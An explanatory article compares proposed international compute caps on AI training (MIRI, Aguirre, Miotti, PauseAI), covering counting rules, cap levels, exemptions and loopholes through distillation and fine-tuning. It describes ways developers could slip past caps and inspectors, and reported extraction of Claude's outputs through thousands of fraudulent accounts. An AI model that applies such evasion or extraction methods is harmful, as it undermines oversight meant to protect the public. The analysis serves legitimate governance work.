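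The exemption makes sense for predicting capability. Training ten small models and keeping the best usually gives a somewhat better small model, but one far less capable than a single run with ten times the compute would produce. The exemption is harder to enforce, because an inspector who sees chips perform 2 × 10^24 operations has to trust the developer's account of how those operations divide into trials. MIRI's oversight threshold would help, because inspectors would have to approve each of the ten trials in advance.

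### Training in stages

A developer may train a model, release it and resume training months later. Aguirre adds the stages together, so the total for a fine-tuned model is the compute for the original model plus the compute for fine-tuning and for preparing its data. The AI Act also refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation.

MIRI's limits apply to individual runs, and it sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, mainly to restrict further work on existing models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares verification and enforcement plans, and none of the seven other proposals it covers forbids post-training above a separate threshold. MIRI does not specify when two periods of training count as one run, or whether successive rounds of post-training are added together. Inspectors would see the code, the data and a FLOP estimate for each stage above the oversight threshold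 and could refuse permission, but they would be relying on their own judgment, which a numerical cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found a similar gap in the US executive order, which did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. They argue against counting all fine-tuning, because it usually takes little compute and is so common that more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models were online at the end of 2024. They would count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the original training compute, whether all at once or in stages.

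The 15% comes from a scaling law. In the data they used, loss varied by about 1% for reasons unrelated to compute, so they looked for a fall of 2%, which would be clear evidence of improvement. If loss falls in proportion to compute^(−0.15), the compute has to grow by a factor of

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

which is an increase of 14.4%, rounded up to 15%.

The provision for instalments is essential because if regulators judged each stage separately, the uncounted stages could add up without limit. With the provision, uncounted fine-tuning can never exceed 15% of the original compute, which is less than the usual error in estimating a total. The rule's weakness is its reliance on loss, which misses much of what post-training adds. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1 to 1% of the pre-training compute.

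They also suggest adjusting the count for models built by enlarging a smaller one, which they estimate saves 20 to 76% of the compute. At 76%, training the model from scratch would have taken about four times as many operations as the developer performed. An adjusted total might reflect capability better, but inspectors can only check operations that took place, so they would have to accept somebody's estimate of the saving.

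Combining finished models can make a larger difference to the count. Erben and colleagues give the example of a developer who joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. Adding their compute gives 10^26 FLOP, while counting only the largest model gives 10^25. They prefer to count only the largest because combining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities, but they concede that regulators may have to change the rule if developers exploit it. The European Commission counts the compute used to train all the combined parameters, which would give 10^26. Recursive counting also adds the compute used to train earlier models that contributed only data.

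### Margins of error

Two people who agree on what to count can still get different totals. Erben and colleagues compared the hardware estimate with the one from the usual formula in 23 cases and found that the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Recomputation could explain part of such a gap. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 operations to the usual 6, an increase of a third. The Commission's guidelines exclude these extra operations, although the chips still perform them.

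Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators use an average. Their report specifies the geometric mean in the main text but the harmonic mean in the annex. The difference is trivial for most purposes, but with estimates of 0.85 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^24 FLOP, the geometric mean is just above MIRI's cap and the harmonic mean is just below it.

The European Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30%, which is good enough for a filter. A ban also has to settle who bears the risk of an error. With the same margin, a developer who reported 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.17 × 10^24. A treaty could require the highest value within the margin of error to stay under the 10^24 FLOP cap, which would limit planned runs to an estimated 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

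## Where the proposals set the cap

The proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand, while different counting rules can change a model's total by a factor of ten or more. The lowest cap, 10^24 FLOP, is less than the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The highest, 10^27 FLOP, is more than the total for any model in Epoch AI's public figures.

Five proposals besides PauseAI's set caps between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. The oldest, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), sets its cap at 10^24 and is the draft that counts in 32-bit operations. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, both set it at 10^27. *Building the Pause Button*, co-written by PauseAI's founder, uses PauseAI's figure of 10^25. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 sets the cap at 10^24. The table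 takes its numbers for *A Narrow Path* and *Building the Pause Button* from the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU*.

| Proposal | Date | Cap (FLOP) | Oversight threshold (FLOP) | Speed limit (FLOP/s) | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 2023 | 10^24 | 10^21 | None | Stop human-level and superhuman AI until the world is confident of controlling it |
| Keep the Future Human | March 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | Prevent runaway superintelligence while still allowing some powerful systems |
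| *A Narrow Path* | April 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | Prevent superintelligence for 20 years |
| *Building the Pause Button* | June 2025 | 10^25 | None | None | Prevent dangerous training runs by restricting access to compute |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | November 2025 | 10^24 | 10^22 | None, but clusters above 16 H100-equivalents need monitoring | Prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely, possibly for decades |

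The caps show no steady trend over time and no clear split by author. Miotti is lead author on proposals at both ends of the range.

### What happens below the cap

Four of the five proposals have an oversight threshold as well as a cap. The cap is a thousand times higher than the threshold in Miotti's draft and a hundred times higher in the other three. The proposals differ much more in what they require of developers between the two levels than in these ratios.

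MIRI's draft has the strictest rules for starting a run. Inspectors representing the United States and China must both be present at the training site and approve the run in writing. The training code may use only methods on an approved list. During the run, the treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities. Scher and colleagues would also have the treaty presume that a developer who exceeds the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, so an inspector would not have to prove intent.

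This middle band partly guards against a cap that is too high. If dangerous abilities appeared gradually in models trained with 10^23 FLOP, inspectors would have a chance to notice before anyone reached 10^24. The band also helps show whether the treaty's research ban is working. If it is, models trained with the same compute should not get much better from year to year, so steady improvement would be a sign to the technical body that somebody was finding better methods.

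MIRI put the lower limit at 10^22 FLOP so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach that limit at full speed, or 18 days at a more realistic 40% of full speed. Scher and colleagues add that models trained at this scale with current methods have so far seemed harmless.

Miotti's lower limit is much harder to defend. Anyone developing or using a system above 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as third-party audits and formal risk assessments. At late 2026 prices, that much compute costs a few hundred dollars. The rule would cover iGPT-L, an OpenAI image model from 2020. A student who ran such a model on a laptop might have to show that they follow suitable safeguards, which seems out of proportion to any danger the model poses.

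*How to Catch a GPU* classes Aguirre's 10^25 FLOP threshold as a licensing rule, but the appendix to his *Keep the Future Human* requires only that developers register training runs above it with a regulator. Aguirre would require permission for the hardware instead, so clusters faster than 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly a thousand H100s, would need regular approval from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Separate safety rules would apply to systems according to their autonomy, generality and intelligence, whatever their training compute.

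### Why the caps differ by a factor of a thousand

A proposal that has other ways of controlling dangerous models can set a high cap. Aguirre has several, including strict liability, safety cases and his limit on running speed, so his cap is only a backstop. He chose the exact figure because it was more compute than any AI system had been trained with at the time. He thought a better understanding of how capability grows with compute might justify a different number.

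A cap of 10^27 FLOP would have allowed training runs only slightly more than twice as large as the one for Grok 3, which xAI had just released. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) had earlier left the cap blank, but suggested that a much lower level, 10^25 FLOP, might mark the line between AI that competes with typical humans and AI that surpasses them. Training GPT-4 took roughly that much. He noted that humans have ten times as many neurons as bears, and speculated that a tenfold difference in training could matter as much. The analogy is loose, since nobody knows how to convert training compute into neurons. By March 2025 several developers had gone well past 10^25 without producing a superintelligence, which is a fair reason to raise the estimate. But if advocates always put the cap just above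 the largest existing model, it forbids only models larger than that, and each new proposal permits everything developers have built since the last one.

*A Narrow Path* sets the same cap within a more restrictive plan. Aguirre describes it as channelling all frontier development through a single international body, with outright prohibitions where his own plan has graduated restrictions. He endorses it, although he expects it to need even more political will. Miotti's 2023 draft also bans human-level AI and superintelligence outright but sets its cap at 10^24, so the bans do not fully explain the higher cap in *A Narrow Path*. One difference is that the 2023 draft leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. Until those succeeded, the plan would have had to rely mainly on its compute cap.

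MIRI trusts other safeguards the least. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If a regulator cannot tell a safe superintelligence from an unsafe one, licensing does not help, and the cap has to be low enough that nobody could plausibly build a superintelligence.

### How MIRI arrived at 10^24

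MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. MIRI thinks nobody can estimate how much compute is needed for superintelligence, or for an AI that could do AI research by itself, so the cap can't be set in the natural way, by staying well below such an estimate.

Scaling laws are the obvious forecasting tool, but they predict loss, and MIRI points out that a forecaster would have to connect that loss to some ability that matters. One approach is to estimate how low the loss must be before nobody can distinguish a model's output from a human's. Another is to look for a correlation between loss, or compute, and benchmark scores, but then someone has to show that the benchmark reflects real work, which is notoriously difficult. Scaling laws also assume fixed methods and data, while both are improving quickly.

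MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if a halt stopped that improvement. Negotiators would therefore have to set the cap before they had the evidence they need to set it well.

MIRI describes its choice of cap as a gamble, which involves two bets. The first is that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the treaty begins. The second is that runs below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody would monitor, would be too small to produce one even with methods discovered through illegal research.

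An invented example illustrates the risk in the first gamble. Suppose someone is certain that superintelligence needs between 10^23 and 10^33 FLOP with today's methods, and thinks the minimum is equally likely to fall in each tenfold interval of that range. A cap at 10^24 then has a 10% chance of being too high, rising to 20% at 10^25 and 40% at 10^27. For anyone whose uncertainty covers many powers of ten, each tenfold increase in the cap adds noticeable risk, and no particular cap stands out as the safe one. Someone who thought the minimum was 10^30 would see no danger in any of these three caps.

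A cap that is too low is also easier to correct than one that is too high, because governments can raise it. If the cap is too high and someone trains a dangerous model, governments have to control every computer that could run that model as well as every computer that could train another. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using a model once its developer has published the parameters. An AI that could automate AI research might also find methods that need less compute, which would weaken the cap.

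This asymmetry is a good argument for starting with a low cap, but it ignores politics. Governments may never adopt a cap that forbids so much, or may abandon it once its drawbacks become clear, and in either case it would protect nobody. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

MIRI also thought the best models of late 2025 might be close to dangerous. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. There was anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up research inside the companies, and OpenAI had announced plans for a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIRI did not consider these models dangerous in the sense that mattered for the treaty, but it could not tell how much margin was left.

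Part of that margin would disappear before the treaty began. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after it wrote, and the first of those years has now passed without a treaty. It used an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, though it suspected the true rate was faster. At the threefold rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the start of the treaty would achieve what 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP achieved in late 2025. The lower figure is close to DeepSeek-V3's total and the upper one is almost 10^25. In the invented example above, two years of such progress would raise the chance that a cap at 10^24 is too high from 10% to nearly 20%.

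A higher cap would be easier to enforce, though, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than a run of 10^24 on 1,000. MIRI's draft would let groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents go unmonitored. A group of 16 would need 730 days at full speed to reach the cap, or about five years at 40% of full speed. MIRI hopes that such a long run would attract attention, but admits that inspectors probably can't monitor clusters of that size reliably.

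MIRI says it chose not to give ease of monitoring much weight, but a reader's comment below its explanation argues that enforcement should matter more. If 10^20 FLOP were enough for superintelligence, a single H100 could do the training in a little over a day. The commenter thinks this is possible and concludes that a plan should not depend on preventing such training. That conclusion is right, since a limit that nobody can enforce gives no protection, but it does not help much in choosing between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, because inspectors might be able to enforce either.

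People can also want a low cap for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. MIRI gives the example of someone who worries about job losses and wants no new model to surpass existing ones, since even small improvements could affect employment. MIRI does not share that goal, but it proposes a similar cap as a precaution.

### What each cap would forbid today

A cap at 10^24 FLOP would rule out training new models with as much compute as many existing ones used. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models exceeded that level in mid-2025, and the number can only have grown since. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Far fewer, including Grok 3 and Grok 4, have public estimates above 10^26, and no model has a public estimate above 10^27.

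The next table shows whether a developer could do a new training run as large as the one that produced each of five existing models.

| New run the size of | Training compute (FLOP) | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Forbidden by MIRI; depends on number format under Miotti | Allowed | Allowed |
| gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model | 5 × 10^24 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
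| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed with registration or a licence |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed with registration or a licence |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed with registration or a licence |

The two proposals with a cap of 10^24 would treat existing models very differently. Miotti's draft would require governments to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the cap. Read literally, this would shut down GPT-4 and every other existing model above the cap, including the most popular AI services, on the day it took effect. Anyone with a downloaded copy of such a model would have to delete it. MIRI's treaty would leave all existing models in use, so the public might notice little at first.

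*Building the Pause Button* proposes a cap of 10^25 FLOP, which is between the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 and that of GPT-4. The cap would prohibit the largest training runs but allow new models trained with several times the compute of DeepSeek-V3.

A cap of 10^27 FLOP would restrict only runs larger than any in Epoch AI's public figures, and progress does not seem to depend only on such runs. Anthropic could have trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than a tenth of Aguirre's limit each. Anyone who thinks current methods could produce a dangerous system within a few years should find this cap too weak on its own. Aguirre also proposes other measures, and if the cap is too weak, his proposal depends on them.

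### What a low cap costs

Aguirre's 2023 essay makes the most detailed case that people would lose little under a cap, much of it about narrow systems. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, took roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP to train, which is about a 100,000th of GPT-4's training compute and below even Miotti's oversight threshold. Software that recognizes speech or plays games is also far smaller than a leading language model. Aguirre expects developers under a cap to focus on specialized models and on combinations of smaller systems whose communication people can read.

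For general models, the argument gives weaker support to MIRI's figure. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if nobody built anything bigger. But Webb assumed that developers would keep improving models of that size. A cap at 10^24 would prevent them from training new models that large, and MIRI would also restrict research into better methods. Existing models would still spread into more workplaces, and people would find new uses for them, but the models would hardly improve.

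A cap would mean giving up some serious benefits. Aguirre lists cures for many or all diseases and new sources of energy among the things people hope to gain from superhuman AI. He thinks capped systems could achieve many of these things more slowly, and that humanity can always decide to go further once it knows how to do so safely, when almost everyone would still benefit. The exceptions include people who die in the meantime of diseases that faster progress might have cured. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and the caps differ because people disagree about that likelihood.

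As a compromise, Keep the Future Human would allow narrow tools, as well as general models that answer questions but do not act on their own. A compute cap can't separate passive models from autonomous ones, since both may take the same amount of training, so Aguirre uses liability to do it. Developers could escape the strictest liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, or that its training stayed below some level at least ten times lower than the cap. Above 10^27 FLOP, the ban would apply to every kind of system until countries agreed to lift it.

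### Exemptions for medicine, cars and safety tests

MIRI's much lower cap needs more exceptions. Its draft lets the treaty's technical body create them for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body's director-general considers safe. An exception can either permit a run above the cap under supervision or create a presumption that inspectors will approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China could each veto any exception.

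Carve-outs reduce the benefits lost to a low cap, but someone has to decide whether a proposed model is really medical. A system that predicts how a molecule binds to a protein is an easy case. One that reads the whole medical literature, talks to patients and plans their treatment would need much of the general ability that the treaty aims to restrict, but its developer could sincerely call it medical technology.

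Self-driving cars raise the same difficulty. Aguirre points out that driving looks like a narrow task and that relatively small systems can do it fairly reliably, but the final gains in reliability seem to require extensive knowledge of the real world. An exemption for self-driving cars might therefore be most useful for the models that are hardest to call narrow.

The exemption for safety evaluations is easier to justify, since evaluators may have to train a model further to find out what it could do in the wrong hands. These evaluations would still need tight security, because a successful test of this kind produces a more dangerous model than the original.

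The vetoes should keep the exemptions few, but they would also let either country block the other's medical or automotive projects for commercial reasons, and the draft gives no standard for challenging a refusal. Miotti's treaty avoids these disputes by having no carve-outs, so its cap applies to cancer models as well as chatbots.

### Treaties that set limits below existing arsenals

Scher and colleagues cite arms-control treaties as precedents for setting a cap below what countries have already built. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of the United States and other naval powers, which had to scrap dozens of capital ships, the largest warships of the time. In the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to deploy no more than 6,000 nuclear warheads, which meant phasing out more than 4,000 apiece.

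Their third precedent, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, limited size instead of quantity. It capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons to hinder the development of larger warheads. This is the closest match to a compute cap because it restricted an activity that leads to more powerful weapons without restricting existing ones. Scher and colleagues also favor numerical limits in general because they prevent disputes over how to interpret vaguer language.

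MIRI asks for less than the naval and START treaties did in that nobody would have to destroy a model, but it requires much stricter compliance. A country that secretly kept a few dozen extra warheads under START would hardly have changed the balance between two arsenals of thousands. MIRI believes that a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal, so its treaty could not tolerate even one successful violation. Scher and colleagues claim only that the precedents show such limits to be politically and practically feasible, not that they are sure to achieve their purpose here.

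The naval treaty also shows how a numerical limit can become a target. It restricted warships other than capital ships and aircraft carriers to 10,000 tons, and the main navies responded by building cruisers of about that size with as much fighting power as they could fit.

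## Distillation and further training of existing models

A cap limits the compute used in new training runs, but much of a new model's ability can come from runs that finished long before. A developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers, or train an existing model further. Either way, the new run may use a thousandth of the compute of the runs it builds on. Critics see this as a large loophole in any cap, and some advocates reply that the earlier runs should count too.

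### Teacher and student

Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy another, the teacher, which is usually larger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways of doing this. The student can learn to reproduce the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than ordinary text because text shows only the token that somebody wrote. The student can instead train on the teacher's written answers as it would on any other text. The first method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, whereas any customer can collect its answers.

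Training a student model takes relatively little compute because the compute-intensive search for good solutions was done in training its teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, shows how large this search can be. An earlier version, R1-Zero, was trained through reinforcement learning alone. It attempted each question 16 times, and training reinforced the attempts that ended in the right answer. Over 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, it generated about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on AIME, a US mathematics contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

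Each of those answers received a single score. A student model trained on a finished 5,000-token solution gets a correction at every token, and its developer uses no compute on the failed attempts.

### The DeepSeek-R1 experiment

DeepSeek tested how much of R1's ability smaller models could learn this way. It collected about 800,000 samples, including about 600,000 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. A partly trained version of R1 wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 samples covered tasks such as writing and translation.

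DeepSeek then used these samples to fine-tune six open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It gave them no reinforcement learning afterwards. For comparison, it trained one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-32B, with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt.

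| Test | Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning alone | Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

Distillation closed almost four-fifths of the gap to R1 on AIME but less than half of it on the science questions. The pattern is stronger in the smallest student, which has 1.5 billion parameters. It scored 28.9% on AIME, three times the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only 33.8% on the science questions, where GPT-4o scored 49.9%. A small model can apparently learn a method for solving contest problems much more easily than it can absorb the facts stored in a large one.

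Some students could also do things that models of their size had failed to learn by themselves. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve their AIME scores. A later attempt with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 22.3%. The distilled 7-billion-parameter student, which started from a newer base model, scored 55.5%.

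Other developers have found a smaller advantage for distillation over reinforcement learning. When Mistral, a French AI company, ran a similar comparison on a 24-billion-parameter model, distillation averaged 60.7 and reinforcement learning 58.9, according to *Scale or Reason?* (2025). DeepSeek's four scores average 71.6 for distillation and 58.5 for reinforcement learning. In the tests in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a newer model trained with reinforcement learning scored 93.6%, compared with 91.4% for the model distilled from R1 on the same Qwen2.5-32B base.

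The newer result widens the problem for a cap beyond distillation. If a small amount of reinforcement learning on a good base model works as well as copying a teacher, a rule against copying would not cover the reinforcement learning. Both methods start from a base model that somebody had already trained with far more compute.

### How large was the run?

*DeepSeek-R1* gives the figures for an estimate. The set contained 804,745 samples with an average length of 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. For the student with 32 billion parameters, the usual formula gives:

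6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4.3 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP

DeepSeek trained on the data two or three times, for a total of roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. That much compute costs around $1,000 at late 2026 prices. It is about 1/500 of MIRI's training-compute cap and a fifth of MIRI's oversight threshold.

The comparison model probably took more compute to train than the distilled model, and it scored worse. If its answers also averaged about 5,000 tokens, generating them and training on them took about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, three times as much as distillation.

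DeepSeek also used 5,000 chip-hours to create its fine-tuning data, which would be 6 × 10^21 FLOP at the speed its chips reached when pre-training DeepSeek-V3. The true figure is probably lower, because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text. Including this work, the total is still below 10^22 FLOP.

Counting the base model's pre-training makes the total much larger. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that the Llama 3 models were trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. If Qwen2.5-32B was trained on about as many, its pre-training took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and anything above 5.2 trillion tokens would put it over 10^24. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the teacher model, R1.

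The next table shows compute under three counting rules for this student and a smaller one, which DeepSeek built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so anything above 1 exceeds MIRI's cap.

| What counts | 32-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| The distillation run alone | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| The run and its base model | 3 | 0.75 |
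| The run, its base model and the teacher | 7 | 5 |

A cap of 10^24 would forbid the larger student if the base model's training compute were counted. The smaller student exceeds that cap only if the teacher's compute is counted too, yet it scored 50.4% on AIME, slightly more than the model four times its size that had reinforcement learning alone. Both students would be legal under a cap of 10^25 or 10^27, whichever counting rule applied.

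### What laboratories allege about their rivals

DeepSeek distilled its own model and published the details. In other cases the teacher model belongs to a competitor, and the two companies may not agree on what happened. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, about twenty times the number of samples in the R1 experiment. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect model outputs.

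The reported numbers have since grown. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and says it made their training significantly faster and cheaper. It also says DeepSeek used distillation to train R1 and V3.

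Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and the number of exchanges does not show how much of a rival's ability came from them. But nobody seriously disputes that distillation works. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that leading laboratories routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to rivals distilling its models without permission, partly because the resulting models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons.

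### Counting the teacher

Recursive counting is the most direct reply to the objection. It adds to a model's total the compute of every earlier model that contributed to it, so a student's total cannot be low if its teacher's was high. Aguirre's version uses a compute causal graph. If some of a model's training data came from another model, Keep the Future Human traces the graph back through that model, then through any model behind it, and so on. It says explicitly that a distilled model's total includes the compute of the larger model that supplied its training data.

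The July 2023 proposal that weights operations by number format has a similar rule. It counts all computations in a planned run's history back to before September 2021, including those for base models and for any model that may have generated some of the data.

In principle, counting a teacher model's training compute toward its student's total deals with distillation well. A developer could not train a large model, use it to teach a small one and report only the small one's compute. Nor could a developer build up ability through a long series of students, each trained with less compute than the cap, because each student's total would include the compute used to train all its predecessors.

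The rule depends on knowing a model's history, though, and R1's history is disputed. *DeepSeek-R1* says that its base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that DeepSeek extracted reasoning and other abilities from American models to train R1. Both statements could be true, since the paper's statement covers only pre-training. If one of those American models took as much compute to train as GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, including it would raise R1's total from 4 × 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, putting R1 over a cap of 10^25 that it otherwise meets. An inspector who looked only at DeepSeek's chips could not tell which total was right.

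Even an honest developer may not know whether its model learned from another model's output. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some web pages in the base model's training data contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. Anyone who collects web text today will pick up such material. *Keep the Future Human* proposes that regulators assume a connection unless there is a clear reason to think the earlier computation made no difference. On a strict reading, this rule would add all of GPT-4's training compute to a new model's total if the training data included one page of GPT-4's writing.

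This would make a low cap unworkable. At 10^24 FLOP, it would forbid every new model that learned from the recent web, including a spam filter small enough to run on a phone. Even Aguirre's own cap of 10^27 might not be high enough. The public estimates for Grok 3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 add up to 1.1 × 10^27, so a new model could exceed the cap before its own training began if its data included text from all three. (The sum would be lower if xAI built one Grok model on the other, because shared compute should count only once.)

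Aguirre's recursion stops where a human has significantly changed the input, but people and models now often edit the same text in turn. To prepare some of R1's first training examples, DeepSeek had people rewrite R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model then rewrote further examples in the same way, and people checked the results. The wording had changed a great deal, but the reasoning was still largely R1-Zero's. Whether R1-Zero's compute counts depends on what "significantly" means, and a developer close to the cap would have an incentive to count even minor edits as significant.

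A more practical version would count a teacher model's training compute only when the developer deliberately trained on the teacher's outputs. This would exclude AI-generated text picked up incidentally from the web but still cover the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. However, the total would then depend on the developer's intent, which is hard to measure.

### The September 2021 safe harbour

The 2023 proposal uses a cutoff date to deal with web data. A developer does not have to account for any earlier computation if everything that goes into the run is either random numbers or data that provably existed before September 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT more than a year after that date, so text from before it contains very little AI writing. The developer must also put the data in random order, presumably to prevent anyone from hiding information in the sequence.

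This rule is much easier to check than a causal graph. An inspector needs dated copies of the data and proof that training started from random weights, but does not have to judge who wrote each page. The rule also excludes both shortcuts, since further training starts from a finished base model and distillation from R1 uses answers that did not exist in 2021.

A model in the safe harbour would have no information about events, research or software more recent than the permitted data. Its developer could not fine-tune it on new examples of good answers, even if people had written every word of them. Most models people would want to use fall outside the safe harbour, and their developers would still have to trace the sources of their data. As the permitted data aged, more of these models would fall outside it each year.

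The safe harbour would suit some scientific and historical models, and researchers who want to study how models learn without the influence of earlier ones. As a general rule for language models, it would effectively ban training on recent text unless the developer could document where it came from.

### Models that already exist

Recursive counting has a further problem when the teacher or base model is already public. If a cap of 10^24 counted R1's compute toward every student, it would forbid even a tiny model trained on R1's answers, while anyone could still download and use R1 itself, which is more capable. The ban would achieve little unless the student was a step toward something stronger than R1.

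Fine-tuning runs into the same difficulty. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the base models DeepSeek used, took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train if it was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. If a treaty capped cumulative compute at 10^24 FLOP, the model would be over the limit before any fine-tuning began, so nobody could legally fine-tune it, not even a hospital that wanted it to use local medical terms.

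MIRI's draft sets a separate post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, which covers all further training of models that existed before the treaty. The limit is mainly a response to the 50 to 100 models already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of which have public parameters. Scher and colleagues think that governments cannot stop people from using these models but can prevent large modifications to them.

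The limit also stops a developer from taking a model such as DeepSeek-V3, calling the next stage of training a new run, and claiming the full 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's rule allows a tenth of that, about 3% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and 0.5% of the compute used to train GPT-4. The most heavily trained models can therefore be given the least further training relative to their original training, which makes sense if they are the closest to being dangerous.

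MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP may be too high. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 101,000 chip-hours, which is 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP at the speed of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. The actual figure is probably somewhat lower, because so much of the work was writing answers. So a run of about the size MIRI would permit raised a model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. Most leading models have since had training of this kind, and repeating it would not bring the same gain. But someone who set the limit in 2024, on the evidence that post-training took little compute and changed little, would have failed to anticipate one of the largest improvements of the following year.

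Besides capping compute, the treaty has a list of approved methods, which also applies to post-training above 10^22 FLOP. If such a list had existed in 2024, R1-Zero's method might not have been on it, and inspectors could have stopped the run whatever its size. But distilling R1 into the 32-billion-parameter student took much less than 10^22 FLOP, so a developer could repeat it without telling anyone.

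In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the articles that define training runs and set the limits do not count a teacher model's compute. Generating answers with a teacher does not change any model's parameters, so it is not a training run, and the teacher's own training was a separate run. A developer could ask to train a new model with almost 10^24 FLOP on text from the best existing models, and the total would not include any compute for those models. Inspectors could still refuse, and the draft lists data generation among the methods of frontier development that the treaty is concerned with, but the formula would not forbid the run.

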